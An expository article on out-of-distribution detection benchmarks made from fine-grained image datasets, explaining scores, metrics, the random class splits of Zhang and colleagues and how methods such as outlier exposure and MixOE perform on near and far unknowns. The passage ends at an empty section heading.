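# Coarse-grained and fine-grained out-of-distribution benchmarks built from fine-grained image datasets

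## The detection task, the datasets and the scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the categories a machine-learning model has learned. For example, an image classifier that has learned 200 bird species can only answer with one of those 200 names, so it will give one of them to a photograph of a 201st species or even of a car, possibly with high confidence. An OOD detector is an additional step that should flag both photographs. The car is called a coarse-grained (or far) OOD image because it is not a bird at all, and the new species is called a fine-grained (or near) one.

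Both cases occur in practice. *Towards Combined Open Set Recognition and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Fine-grained Classification* (Gillert and von Lukas, 2021) cites an estimate of more than 18,000 bird species. Most species have too few photographs to train on, and the makers of a bird classifier have little control over whether people use it on birds at all. Benchmark builders imitate this situation by taking a dataset of closely related classes and training on only some of them, the known classes. The remaining held-out classes appear at test time as near unknowns, and images from unrelated datasets serve as far unknowns.

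### From an image to a score

A neural network processes an image in layers. The second-to-last, or penultimate, layer produces a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, the network behind many of these experiments). The features work like coordinates: images that look alike to the network land close together. The last layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each known class. That raw sum is the class's logit, zₖ for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

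pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest pₖ. The probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes alone, so no probability is left for unknown classes.

A detector boils these outputs down to a single number per image, high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones, and compares it with a threshold. Anything below the threshold gets flagged. Three such scores come up again and again:

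- Maximum softmax probability: MSP = maxₖ pₖ
- Maximum logit score: MLS = maxₖ zₖ
- Energy score: T · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T), where T is a constant called the temperature

The energy score omits the minus sign in the standard definition of energy so that familiar images get high values. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tried temperatures of 1, 10 and 100 for this score and chose 1 for all four of their datasets.

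MSP is the standard baseline. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, prefer MLS, and their reason lies in the softmax formula. Images of new classes tend to produce features of smaller overall magnitude than images of known classes, and the division in the softmax throws much of that information away. A made-up classifier with three classes shows the effect:

| Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy score (T = 1) |
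|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | 3 | 3.02 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 0.498 | 6 | 6.70 |

The second image's logits are all lower than the first's by the same amount, so MSP is the same for both images, while MLS and energy differ. The third image fits two known classes equally well. MSP drops by half, MLS stays the same, and the energy score rises because two classes now have high logits. Which behaviour is better depends on how unknown images affect the logits, which has to be determined empirically. Other detectors bypass the logits and measure how far an image lies from the known classes in feature space.

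### Measuring a detector

Suppose a bird classifier scores ten test images. Five show known species and score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 (the last is a blurred photograph). Three show new species and score 6.5, 5 and 4. Two show cars and score 2 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, so a detector that guesses gets 50%. The five known and five unknown images here form 25 pairs. The known images that score 9, 8 and 7 outrank all five unknowns, which makes 15 pairs. The image that scores 6 outranks four unknowns, and the blurred one that scores 3 outranks only the two cars. The total is 21 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%.

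TNR95 is the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, so the threshold must accept at least 95% of the known images. With only five known images, it must accept all five, which sets the threshold at 3. This threshold rejects the two cars but accepts all three new species, so TNR95 is 2 in 5, or 40%. Some authors report FPR95, the share of unknown images accepted at the same threshold. This equals 100% minus TNR95.

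Pooling the unknowns hides the difference between the cars and the new species. Against the cars alone, AUROC and TNR95 are both 100%. Against the new species alone, AUROC is 73% (11 of 15 pairs ranked correctly) and TNR95 is zero. This is why benchmarks keep near and far tests separate.

The toy set also shows that a single image can change TNR95 much more than AUROC. If the blurred photograph had scored 5.5, AUROC over all ten images would have risen from 84% to 92%, and TNR95 from 40% to 80%. No single image has this much influence in a test set of thousands, but the lowest-scoring 5% of the known images still determine the TNR95 threshold. Gillert and von Lukas consider this a weakness of the measure. Zhang and colleagues like TNR95 because a high value is much harder to reach than a high AUROC, so it separates detectors better.

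Gillert and von Lukas tested the opening example by training a classifier on 150 bird species and scoring images with ODIN. This detector slightly perturbs the input and divides the logits by a large temperature before computing the softmax.

| Test images | AUROC | TNR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 98.1% | 91% |
| Cats and dogs | 81.3% | 26% |
| 50 held-out bird species | 76.9% | 19% |

The rows report slightly different measurements. For the cars and pets, the researchers counted held-out bird species as familiar, because the aim was to separate all birds from everything else. The scores for cars and new birds still differ greatly. The detector missed about three quarters of the pets, even though they would ordinarily be considered "far" from birds. Gillert and von Lukas suggest that this is because mammals have body parts, such as heads and eyes, that resemble those of birds.

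### The datasets

A dataset is fine-grained when all its classes are variants of one everyday category, such as birds or cars. Images from different classes look much alike, while images within a class can vary widely in pose, lighting and background. Most of the material here comes from five datasets.

Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, built FGVC-Aircraft from the pictures of about ten aircraft spotters. Its three useful label levels are manufacturer (Boeing), family (Boeing 737) and variant (737-700). Variants group finer models that nobody could tell apart from a photograph of the exterior; 737-700 covers 87 of them. Variants can still differ only slightly. Several Boeing variants differ mostly in length, and counting windows may be the best way to distinguish them. Their classifier correctly identified 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons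 and 6.1% of 737-300s, and averaged 48.7% over all variants. The ResNet-50 networks of Zhang and colleagues classified about 90% of test images correctly when choosing among 90 variants.

Because there were so few photographers, the same airport or airline might recur within a class. Maji and colleagues therefore selected 100 images per variant that differed as much as possible in photographer, time, airline and airport. The accuracy of their baseline classifiers fell substantially, which suggests that the classifiers had benefited from the repetition. The dataset is still in use. The 2026 paper *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* studies a network trained on its 70 families.

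The usual bird dataset is CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), whose annotators marked every image for 312 visual attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018) sorted the CUB-200-2011 species into genera, families and orders in *Fine-Grained Representation Learning and Recognition by Exploiting Hierarchical Semantic Embedding*. They also assembled Butterfly-200, a butterfly dataset with a similar taxonomy and at least 30 images per species. Stanford Cars labels each vehicle by make, model and year. Zhang and colleagues use 255 classes from North American Birds, a second bird dataset.

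| Dataset | Classes | Images | Coarser levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 variants | 10,000 | 70 families, 30 manufacturers |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 16,185 | make, model |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 species | 11,788 | 122 genera, 37 families, 13 orders |
| Butterfly-200 | 200 species | 25,279 | 116 genera, 23 subfamilies, 5 families |
| North American Birds, as Zhang and colleagues use it | 255 | 18,882 in the first of three splits | none used |

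Published counts for the aircraft dataset vary. *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection* (Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich, 2023) gives 10,200 images, 102 variants and 40 manufacturers. The known and held-out classes total 100 variants in each of the benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues and by Vaze and colleagues, which matches the original paper.

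### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

Fleischmann and colleagues distinguish two uses of "fine-grained" in this literature. The term can describe how similar the known classes are to each other, or how close the unknowns are to the known classes. These two properties can vary independently.

The contrast is clearest beside CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten broad classes such as airplane, cat and truck, which much of the field has used to test detectors. CIFAR-100 is a related dataset with 100 classes, and SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from Google Street View.

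| | Unknowns far away | Unknowns close by |
|---|---|---|
| Broad known classes | CIFAR-10 classifier, house numbers | CIFAR-10 classifier, a leopard from CIFAR-100 |
| Narrow known classes | Aircraft-variant classifier, cars | Aircraft-variant classifier, a held-out variant |

The labels sometimes show how narrow the known classes are. All 100 aircraft variants, for example, would fall into the single CIFAR-10 class "airplane". When two datasets share no subject matter, comparing their narrowness requires human judgement or training a network on each to see which is harder. It is also hard to compare how close different sets of unknown classes are to the known ones, because there is little theory for doing so without training a model and measuring its errors. Fleischmann and colleagues use the label hierarchy instead. A manufacturer missing from training should be easier to detect than a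 missing family, and a missing family easier than a missing variant.

The leopard example in the table is the main argument for using narrow known classes. Zhang and colleagues take it from an earlier experiment that counted leopards as unknown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. CIFAR-10 has a class "cat", so it is unclear whether the classifier should reject the leopard or answer "cat". Researchers who study robustness to new subtypes of a known class want it to answer "cat", but a benchmark that treats leopards as unknown counts that answer as an error. A classifier of bird species mostly avoids this difficulty, because a species missing from its list is a new class and no known name is right for it.

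Vaze and colleagues also argue that a classifier trained on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, then tested on bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies, cannot learn from only four classes what counts as a new one. Training on a hundred bird species gives it a fair chance to learn what separates species in general.

The argument is good, but it depends on the choices of the people who defined the labels. A detector should accept an unseen 737-7H4 as a known 737-700 and flag an unseen 737-800, but only because Maji and colleagues merged the 737-7H4 into the 737-700 class and kept the 737-800 separate. Experts' conventions support such decisions in fine-grained datasets, while the label "cat" in CIFAR-10 has no comparable basis.

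### Held-out classes and the case against easy tests

Two research communities work on this problem, one under the name OOD detection and the other under open-set recognition (OSR). OOD detection conventionally trains on one dataset and tests on another, usually unrelated one, while OSR holds out classes from the same dataset. OSR also requires models to classify known images correctly as well as reject unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues note that OOD work permits extra training images as examples of the unknown and covers every sort of shift, including changes in how images look (covariate shift), whereas OSR concerns only new classes (semantic shift). The names are not used strictly, and for much the same test, Zhang and colleagues call a held-out bird species "fine-grained OOD" while Vaze and colleagues call it an open-set class.

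Testing on held-out bird species predates the common use of CIFAR benchmarks. *Local Novelty Detection in Multi-class Recognition Problems* (Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues, 2015) followed a 2013 set-up by Wah and Belongie, drawing 100 known and 50 unknown species at random from CUB and repeating the draw five times. For each test image, the method found the most similar training images and built a small novelty model from those alone, on the reasoning that a new warbler should be compared with other warblers and not with pelicans. The best version used 200 neighbours and reached an AUROC of 59.7%. A single model built from all the training images reached 51.9%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Both relied on hand-designed colour and texture measurements taken at annotated body parts, so the scores are a poor guide to how later networks perform, though they show how hard the task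 first appeared.

From about 2017, researchers usually trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on noise, house numbers, scenes or some other dataset, and scores rose. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) objected that such tests might reward the wrong thing. Datasets differ in cropping, compression, colour and other incidental ways that a good classifier should ignore, and a detector can score well by picking up on these differences without learning anything about objects.

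They supported this with a deliberately crude detector that has no neural network and no representation of objects. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 and flags images whose pixels are improbable under that fit. They scored it by average precision, which measures what share of the flagged images really are unknown as one goes down a list ranked from most to least suspicious.

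| Unknown images | Average precision of the pixel detector |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.21% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten runs | 11.17% |

The five outside datasets did not include house numbers, but Ahmed and Courville expect low-level statistics to suffice there too. The pixel detector failed on only one outside set, cropped LSUN, which consists largely of patches with uniform colour. Measuring how few edges an image contains brought average precision on that set to about 87.5%. Average precision depends on how common the unknowns are, so in the last row, where one class in ten is held out, a random ranking scores about 10%. The pixel detector was near-perfect on four of the five customary tests but practically useless when the unknown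 images came from the same collection as the known ones.

Real networks did better than random ranking on held-out classes, but not by much. With MSP as the score, a classifier with 96% accuracy on its known CIFAR-10 classes had an average precision of 34.9%. Ahmed and Courville also proposed five small fine-grained tests built from ImageNet, each of which holds out one class at a time. MSP reached 23.9% on twelve breeds of hound, against 8.3% for random ranking, and 21.2% on six kinds of spider, against 16.7%.

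The choice of average precision was part of the critique. Unknowns are rare in most applications, and AUROC doesn't account for this. Suppose 1 image in 100 shows a new species and a detector has a TNR95 of 20%. Out of 10,000 images, it catches 20 of the 100 new birds and wrongly flags 495 images of known species, so fewer than 1 in 25 of its flags are correct. Most later benchmarks still report AUROC, so their figures don't show how many flags would be wrong when unknowns are rare.

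Holding out classes does not remove every incidental cue. Ahmed and Courville found that the ringneck snakes in their own snake set, being small, mostly appear in somebody's hand, and that race cars mostly appear on race tracks. A detector could flag these images because of the hand or the track. If everybody uses a single split and it holds out the ringneck snake, methods that exploit such cues will look better than they are. Ahmed and Courville therefore recommend repeating the test with different classes held out.

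## Random held-out classes: the aircraft, car, butterfly and bird splits of Zhang et al.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues repeats each test with different classes held out, as Ahmed and Courville recommend. It has three random splits for each of four datasets, which cover aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Researchers were still publishing results on these twelve splits in 2026, so the scores of old and new detectors are directly comparable.

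Zhang et al. avoided random splits in an earlier version of the paper, *Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mixup Outlier Exposure* (2021). When they trained classifiers on random sets of ten bird species, both classification accuracy and detection scores depended heavily on which species were drawn. To test detection without interference from poor classification, they trained a classifier on all classes of a dataset, ranked the classes by how accurately and confidently it recognised them, and kept roughly the top hundred as known and the rest as unknown. Anyone can repeat this test exactly, but its unknowns are by design the classes that are hardest to recognise, and there is no reason to expect unfamiliar classes in the real world to be the hardest too. Random splits remove this bias, but their scores vary from draw to draw, so three repetitions are better than one.

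### How the splits are made

For each split, Zhang and colleagues:

1. pick at random which classes to hold out and keep the others as known classes;
2. train a ResNet-50 on the training images of the known classes, after setting about a tenth of them aside for validation;
3. score the test images of the known classes, the test images of the held-out classes (the fine-grained unknowns) and images from the other three datasets (the coarse-grained unknowns).

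The coarse-grained unknowns for a butterfly classifier, for example, are aircraft, cars and birds. The networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a general photo collection that includes birds and vehicles.

| First split | Known classes | Held-out classes | Training images | Known test images | Held-out test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | 5,396 | 3,000 | 333 |
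| Cars | 150 | 46 | 5,664 | 6,210 | 1,831 |
| Butterflies | 150 | 50 | 7,072 | 11,513 | 3,458 |
| Birds | 200 | 55 | 7,377 | 8,547 | 2,149 |

The other two splits of each dataset have the same class counts and similar image counts. The training sets are small, with about 37 to 60 images per known class.

Each aircraft split holds out 10 variants, although the main paper gives 12. The class lists that Zhang and colleagues published name ten held-out variants in every split, and the 333 held-out images correspond to ten variants at about 33 test images each. The figure of 12 probably comes from subtracting 90 from a mistaken total of 102 variants. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) also gives the total as 102.

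The 255 bird classes are a subset of North American Birds, which has 555 labels for 400 species because some species have separate labels for different plumages, such as those of adults and juveniles. The 255 classes may be the species that have only one label. The other 145 species would then share the remaining 300 labels, about two each. This selection would be sensible, because a random split of all 555 labels could hold out the juveniles of a species whose adults are a known class, and it would be unclear whether a detector should flag them.

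### Scores of the standard detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested MSP, ODIN and the energy score on the same trained networks. They left out ODIN's perturbation of the input because tuning it may require examples of the unknowns. What remains is the maximum softmax probability after division of the logits by a temperature of 1,000. At such a high temperature the softmax is almost linear, and for K known classes the score is approximately

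(1/K) · (1 + (maxₖ zₖ − z̄) / T)

where z̄ is the average logit. This version of ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the highest logit stands above the average one.

Zhang et al. also tested two detectors that need further training on a set of outliers, photographs unrelated to the known classes. Outlier exposure (OE) trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. EnergyOE trains it to separate the energy scores of known images and outliers by a gap.

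Each cell below shows the TNR95 against coarse-grained unknowns, then against fine-grained unknowns. Both are percentages averaged over the three splits. A detector that guesses at random would get 5%.

| Detector | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.2 / 21.4 | 87.4 / 56.1 | 88.5 / 32.8 | 68.7 / 22.4 |
| ODIN | 82.4 / 20.4 | 98.8 / 50.5 | 95.4 / 33.1 | 77.5 / 22.0 |
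| Energy | 83.0 / 20.3 | 99.4 / 43.8 | 95.4 / 30.6 | 77.1 / 19.2 |
| OE | 98.8 / 20.1 | 99.9 / 52.5 | 93.4 / 31.0 | 98.0 / 21.4 |
| EnergyOE | 99.7 / 22.4 | 100.0 / 46.2 | 97.6 / 30.9 | 99.0 / 19.1 |

Every alternative to MSP is better at rejecting coarse-grained unknowns on all four datasets, but they barely improve on it, if at all, at rejecting held-out classes. The largest fine-grained gain over MSP is one percentage point (EnergyOE on aircraft), and the energy score loses 12 points on cars. On birds, OE raises the coarse-grained figure from 69% to 98%, rejecting nearly every car, butterfly and aircraft, but it still accepts almost four out of five new species.

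The earlier version of their paper shows much the same pattern with different data. It used five datasets, including dogs and flowers, with photographs of scenes as the coarse-grained unknowns. Of the eight detectors it tested, none beat MSP on the held-out classes in four of the datasets. On flowers, OE was slightly better.

### Why outlier exposure misses near classes

OE adds a term to the training loss. Let f(x) be the probabilities that the network assigns to an image x, y the correct label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), and U the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. The loss is

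L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(x_out), U)

Here x_out is an outlier, and L is the cross-entropy −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ between a target t and a prediction p, which is smallest when p equals t. The first term trains the model to classify known images confidently and correctly, and the second trains it to give all classes equal probability on outliers. The constant β sets their relative weight.

The outliers come from WebVision, a collection of web photographs found by searching for the 1,000 ImageNet category names. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left about 1.95 million. They then trained the finished classifier for ten more passes through the known images, with outliers mixed in. Because of the filtering, the outliers contain neither the coarse-grained nor the fine-grained test subjects. OE's success on coarse-grained unknowns therefore comes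 from generalisation. A bird classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on other kinds of photographs also gives them on cars.

To see why this does not extend to new birds, Zhang and colleagues plotted where the images lie in feature space. They froze the trained network and added a layer that compresses its 2,048 features to two numbers, which they used as plot coordinates. They trained this layer to name the known classes, using no unknown images or outliers. On their code page, *Towards OOD detection in fine-grained environments*, they report that the training outliers surround the region containing the coarse-grained unknowns, but the fine-grained unknowns spread over a much broader area that the outliers do not cover. The OE loss specifies what the network should output on known images and on outliers, but it does not directly constrain the space between them, where many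 new species lie.

Points that look close in a two-dimensional plot of 2,048 features may be far apart in the full space. Two experiments from the earlier version avoid this problem by measuring confidence directly. On the dog dataset, OE lowered the network's confidence on photographs of scenes but barely changed its confidence on held-out breeds. Zhang and colleagues then blended dog photographs with scene photographs, pixel by pixel. Even when the dog contributed only 60% or 70% of the blend, both the standard network's and the OE network's confidence was often close to 100%.

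They interpret this as a sign of poor calibration near the known classes. This is debatable for the blends, because a person would also recognise a dog under a faint overlay of a landscape, so high confidence may be right. The result for held-out breeds is stronger evidence, since no known label is correct for those dogs.

### Mixing known images with outliers

Mixture outlier exposure (MixOE), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, fills the space between known images and outliers with artificial training examples. It combines a known image x_in with an outlier x_out and sets the target in the same proportion:

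x̃ = mix(x_in, x_out, λ)

ỹ = λ · y + (1 − λ) · U

The loss becomes

L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(x̃), ỹ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the known image to keep. MixOE-linear blends the two images at every pixel, so that x̃ = λ · x_in + (1 − λ) · x_out, while MixOE-cut pastes a rectangle from the outlier over part of the known image. If λ were always 0, MixOE would be the same as OE.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the known image shows one of 90 aircraft variants. A pixel with brightness 200 in the known image and 100 in the outlier gets 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in the blend. The target for the correct variant is 0.7 + 0.3/90, or 70.3%, and each of the other 89 variants gets 0.3/90, or 0.33%. The table shows the resulting cross-entropy for three predictions, assuming the network spreads the remaining probability evenly.

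| Predicted probability of the correct variant | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.70 |
| 70.3% (equal to the target) | 1.94 |
| 1.1% (equal to all others) | 4.50 |

So the loss penalises both overconfident and completely unsure predictions. Over many examples with different values of λ, the network learns to reduce its confidence gradually as images move away from the known classes. This is meant to give a new aircraft variant an intermediate confidence.

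Training draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform for α = 1 and peaks at 0.5 for α = 2. Zhang and colleagues chose α and β using validation images from the known classes and from WebVision, never from the held-out classes. This keeps the test fair, but it means they tuned the settings on a coarse-grained task. They chose β = 5 for all four datasets, the highest of the three values they tried, so a higher value might have done better.

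| Detector | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.2 / 21.4 | 87.4 / 56.1 | 88.5 / 32.8 | 68.7 / 22.4 |
| MixOE-linear | 91.2 / 27.5 | 99.6 / 63.0 | 94.9 / 38.5 | 86.3 / 26.7 |
| MixOE-cut | 99.3 / 29.5 | 99.9 / 68.9 | 93.9 / 40.2 | 91.9 / 26.7 |

MixOE detects both kinds of unknowns better than MSP on every dataset, with gains of 4 to 13 percentage points on held-out classes. It also raises accuracy on the known classes by about one point on average, whereas OE slightly lowers it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that mixed images close to the known classes act as extra training data, which matters when a class has only a few dozen photographs. On birds, however, MixOE still misses nearly three quarters of new species and is worse than OE at rejecting coarse-grained unknowns (92% against 98%).

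Part of the improvement comes from mixing images rather than from the outliers. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of two known images, without outliers. The cut version raised the fine-grained TNR95 by 9.1 points on cars, compared with 12.8 for MixOE-cut, and by 2.3 points on birds, compared with 4.3. However, it lowered the coarse-grained TNR95 on every dataset, including by 12 points on cars. Their explanation is that a mixture of two labels always gives at least 50% to one of them, so the network never learns to be very unsure.

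Combining this training with ordinary OE lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and TNR95 could fall 10 points below MSP's on coarse-grained unknowns and 20 points below it on fine-grained ones. The two kinds of training examples overlap in feature space but have contradictory targets. The model should predict two likely classes for a mixture of two known images, but none for an outlier in the same place.

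Fleischmann and colleagues later found that adding a term for mixtures of two known images to the MixOE loss does help. They tested this method, TernaryMixOE, on aircraft, holding out whole manufacturers, whole families and single variants, and reported AUROC for each level.

| Training method | Missing manufacturer | Missing family | Missing variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, scored with MSP | 89.1% | 88.4% | 75.4% |
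| OE | 88.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| MixOE-cut | 94.9% | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| TernaryMixOE | 93.6% | 88.8% | 80.8% |

Missing variants are the hardest to detect for every method, which supports the idea of using the label hierarchy to measure difficulty. TernaryMixOE is better than MixOE-cut only at this level, where it rejects half of the unknown aircraft at the usual threshold, compared with 41% for MixOE-cut and 25% for OE.

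Fleischmann and colleagues also measured how well the confidence scores separate held-out aircraft from images of dogs, scenes and cars. OE reached an AUROC of 100%, against 82% for standard training. The OE network has in effect learned to recognise aircraft in general. It almost always assigns lower confidence to a dog, scene or car than to an unknown aircraft, but it is worse than the standard network at telling unknown aircraft from known ones.

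### Newer detectors and the reversed ranking

Li and colleagues tested several newer detectors on the splits of Zhang and colleagues. Three of them leave the trained network unchanged:

- ViM (2022) finds the main directions in which the features of known training images vary. It then measures how much of a new image's features lies outside those directions and combines this with the logits.
- SCALE (2024) multiplies an image's features by a factor that depends on how strongly the largest ones dominate, then computes the energy score.
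- PRO (2025) applies small adversarial changes to the image, because the scores of known and unknown images respond to them differently. The version here uses MSP as its score.

Li and colleagues ran these detectors on the baseline weights from the original benchmark, so differences from MSP come from the scoring method, not the training.

| Detector | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
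| MSP | 71.2 / 21.4 | 87.4 / 56.1 | 88.5 / 32.8 | 68.7 / 22.4 |
| ViM | 100.0 / 7.3 | 99.9 / 17.4 | 98.0 / 22.6 | 84.8 / 8.9 |
| SCALE | 89.5 / 12.0 | 99.7 / 40.3 | 98.4 / 33.0 | 83.6 / 15.7 |
| PRO | 76.4 / 15.8 | 86.6 / 41.8 | 91.7 / 26.5 | 66.7 / 16.5 |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of known aircraft, ViM rejects every coarse-grained unknown but only 7.3% of the new aircraft, barely more than the 5% expected from guessing. Its AUROC on the new aircraft is not as poor, at 75.3% against 80.7% for MSP. ViM ranks most known aircraft above most new ones, but some known aircraft score so low that the threshold must also accept almost all the new ones.

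On aircraft, ViM has the best coarse-grained score, followed by SCALE, energy, ODIN and MSP, and the fine-grained ranking of these five detectors is exactly the reverse. The same is true on cars. (Li and colleagues give ODIN a fine-grained score of 44.5% on cars, while the three splits in the original paper average 50.5%, but the order is the same with either number.) On birds, the reversal is nearly complete. Butterflies are a partial exception because MSP, ODIN and SCALE are practically tied on the held-out species, though ViM is again last. PRO fits the pattern only partly, since it is worse than MSP on held-out classes in all four datasets but also slightly worse on coarse-grained unknowns for cars and birds.

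A hint of this appeared in the earlier version by Zhang and colleagues. Of the five detectors in that version that use a network with standard training, one based on distance in feature space was the best at separating aircraft from scenes and the worst at detecting held-out aircraft.

A developer who averaged the coarse-grained and fine-grained results for an aircraft classifier would prefer ViM (100.0 and 7.3) to MSP (71.2 and 21.4). ViM would be a poor choice if the most likely unknowns were new aircraft, but a good one for a camera that often photographs things other than aircraft.

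Li and colleagues' own method, DFDNet, changes the network instead of the score. It tries to keep the features that identify a class and suppress those that reflect lighting, texture or background. One part blends batch normalisation, which preserves differences between images, with instance normalisation, which removes much of an image's style. It also uses a Fourier transform to split the features into phase, which mostly carries shape, and amplitude, which mostly carries style, and learns how much amplitude to keep. Another part makes the network reconstruct the input image. It rewards accurate reconstruction of the region that was important for classification and poor reconstruction of the rest, so that the features retain little about the background.

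| Detector | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFDNet, scored with MSP | 81.1 / 24.7 | 92.8 / 54.2 | 92.2 / 31.0 | 81.4 / 25.3 |
| DFDNet with MixOE-cut | 99.4 / 30.6 | 100.0 / 70.3 | 95.9 / 41.5 | 95.1 / 30.8 |

With MSP as its score, DFDNet beats the ordinary network on coarse-grained unknowns by 4 to 13 points. On held-out classes, it gains about three points on aircraft and birds but loses about two on cars and butterflies. A step-by-step test on birds suggests that most of its components help with the coarse-grained task. Using both kinds of normalisation raised the fine-grained TNR95 from 22.4% to 25.5%, and the complete system scored 25.3%. Over the same steps, the coarse-grained figure continued to rise, from 73.3% to 81.4%.

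Among the methods that Li and colleagues compared, DFDNet trained with MixOE-cut has the best fine-grained results on all four datasets. It improves on plain MixOE-cut by 1 to 4 points, with the largest gain on birds, but it still misses more than two thirds of the new bird species.

### Experiments that disagree

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, compared about thirty detectors on held-out aircraft and cars and got a different ranking. The November 2025 version includes the following results for held-out classes, converted here from FPR95 to TNR95.

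| Detector | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 36.2% | 41.8% |
| Energy | 48.8% | 40.6% |
| ViM | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| OE | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| MixOE | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| ASCOOD | 52.1% | 59.2% |

Here the energy score and ViM both beat MSP on aircraft, while MixOE does worse than OE and even MSP. On cars, MixOE comes close to the best result. By AUROC, energy still beats MSP on aircraft (85.8% against 80.5%), but ViM is slightly behind MSP, and MixOE is slightly ahead of both MSP and OE.

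These results show that MSP is not always the best score for near unknowns, and that a detector's success on far unknowns does not always predict failure on near ones. The cause of the disagreement is unclear. One known difference is that Regmi used scene photographs, which are less varied than WebVision, as the outliers for OE and MixOE. The training also differs, and a result on aircraft can depend heavily on which variants are held out.

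Regmi's method, ASCOOD, makes outliers from the known training images, without an outside collection. It computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel, then adds a large multiple of that gradient to the image. This destroys the object but leaves most of the background intact, and the network is trained to make uncertain predictions on the result. The outlier therefore shares its surroundings with a known class, like a photograph of a new aircraft at an airport seen in the training images. ASCOOD also standardises each image's features to a fixed spread to limit overconfidence.

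Regmi's tests of this design include another case where one change improved near detection but worsened far detection. With an energy-based loss and ordinary features, the aircraft network rejected 97% of far unknowns and 27% of near ones. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length changed these rates to 60% and 42%. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since ordinary features with a loss that pushes outliers towards equal probabilities gave 93% and 45%.

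### How much the choice of classes matters

The averages for aircraft hide large differences between splits. These are the fine-grained TNR95 figures from Zhang and colleagues:

| Detector | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 29.9% | 15.9% | 18.5% |
| OE | 27.8% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| EnergyOE | 30.3% | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| MixOE-linear | 41.4% | 24.6% | 16.5% |
| MixOE-cut | 39.8% | 23.7% | 24.9% |

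MSP does almost twice as well on the first split as on the second. With this many images, the difference is too large to be sampling noise. If each of 333 images had an independent 21.4% chance of rejection, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, while the observed range is 14. However, the images are not independent, because they show only ten variants. Each variant makes up about a tenth of the unknowns, so the score changes by about 10 points if the detector always catches one variant instead of always missing it.

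Some held-out variants are bound to be easier to detect than others. A Boeing 737 may have several near-identical relatives among the known classes, whereas a fighter jet may have none. Random selection leaves this difficulty to chance, unlike benchmarks that grade held-out classes by their attributes. The three published lists of held-out aircraft overlap slightly and together include only 26 of the 100 variants.

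The ranges are narrower for the datasets with more held-out classes. MSP varies between 53.5% and 58.5% on cars (46 held-out classes), between 29.9% and 36.6% on butterflies (50), and between 22.3% and 22.6% on birds (55). The close agreement on birds is probably partly luck. Each split also needs its own trained network, so differences in training add to the effect of which classes are held out. For example, MSP's coarse-grained score with the car classifiers goes from 95.5% on the first split to 78.8% on the third, although the unknowns are aircraft, butterflies and birds both times.

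A comparison of two detectors can be more reliable than either score alone, because a hard split is usually hard for every detector. It therefore makes sense to subtract the MSP score within each split before averaging. On aircraft, the differences for MixOE-cut are +9.9, +7.8 and +6.4 points, which is good evidence of an improvement, at least with this training procedure. MixOE-linear gives +11.5, +8.7 and −2.0, so its average gain of 6 points is less certain. OE gives −2.1, +0.1 and −2.0, which is enough to show that it brings no substantial benefit on these splits, but not enough to conclude that it does harm.

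Small differences between recent methods deserve similar caution. DFDNet with MixOE-cut leads plain MixOE-cut by about one point on aircraft, or three or four images per split. Li and colleagues report only averages over the splits, so readers can't tell whether the lead holds in all three. Their four-point gain on birds is more convincing because it is measured over far more classes.

### From TNR95 to false alarms

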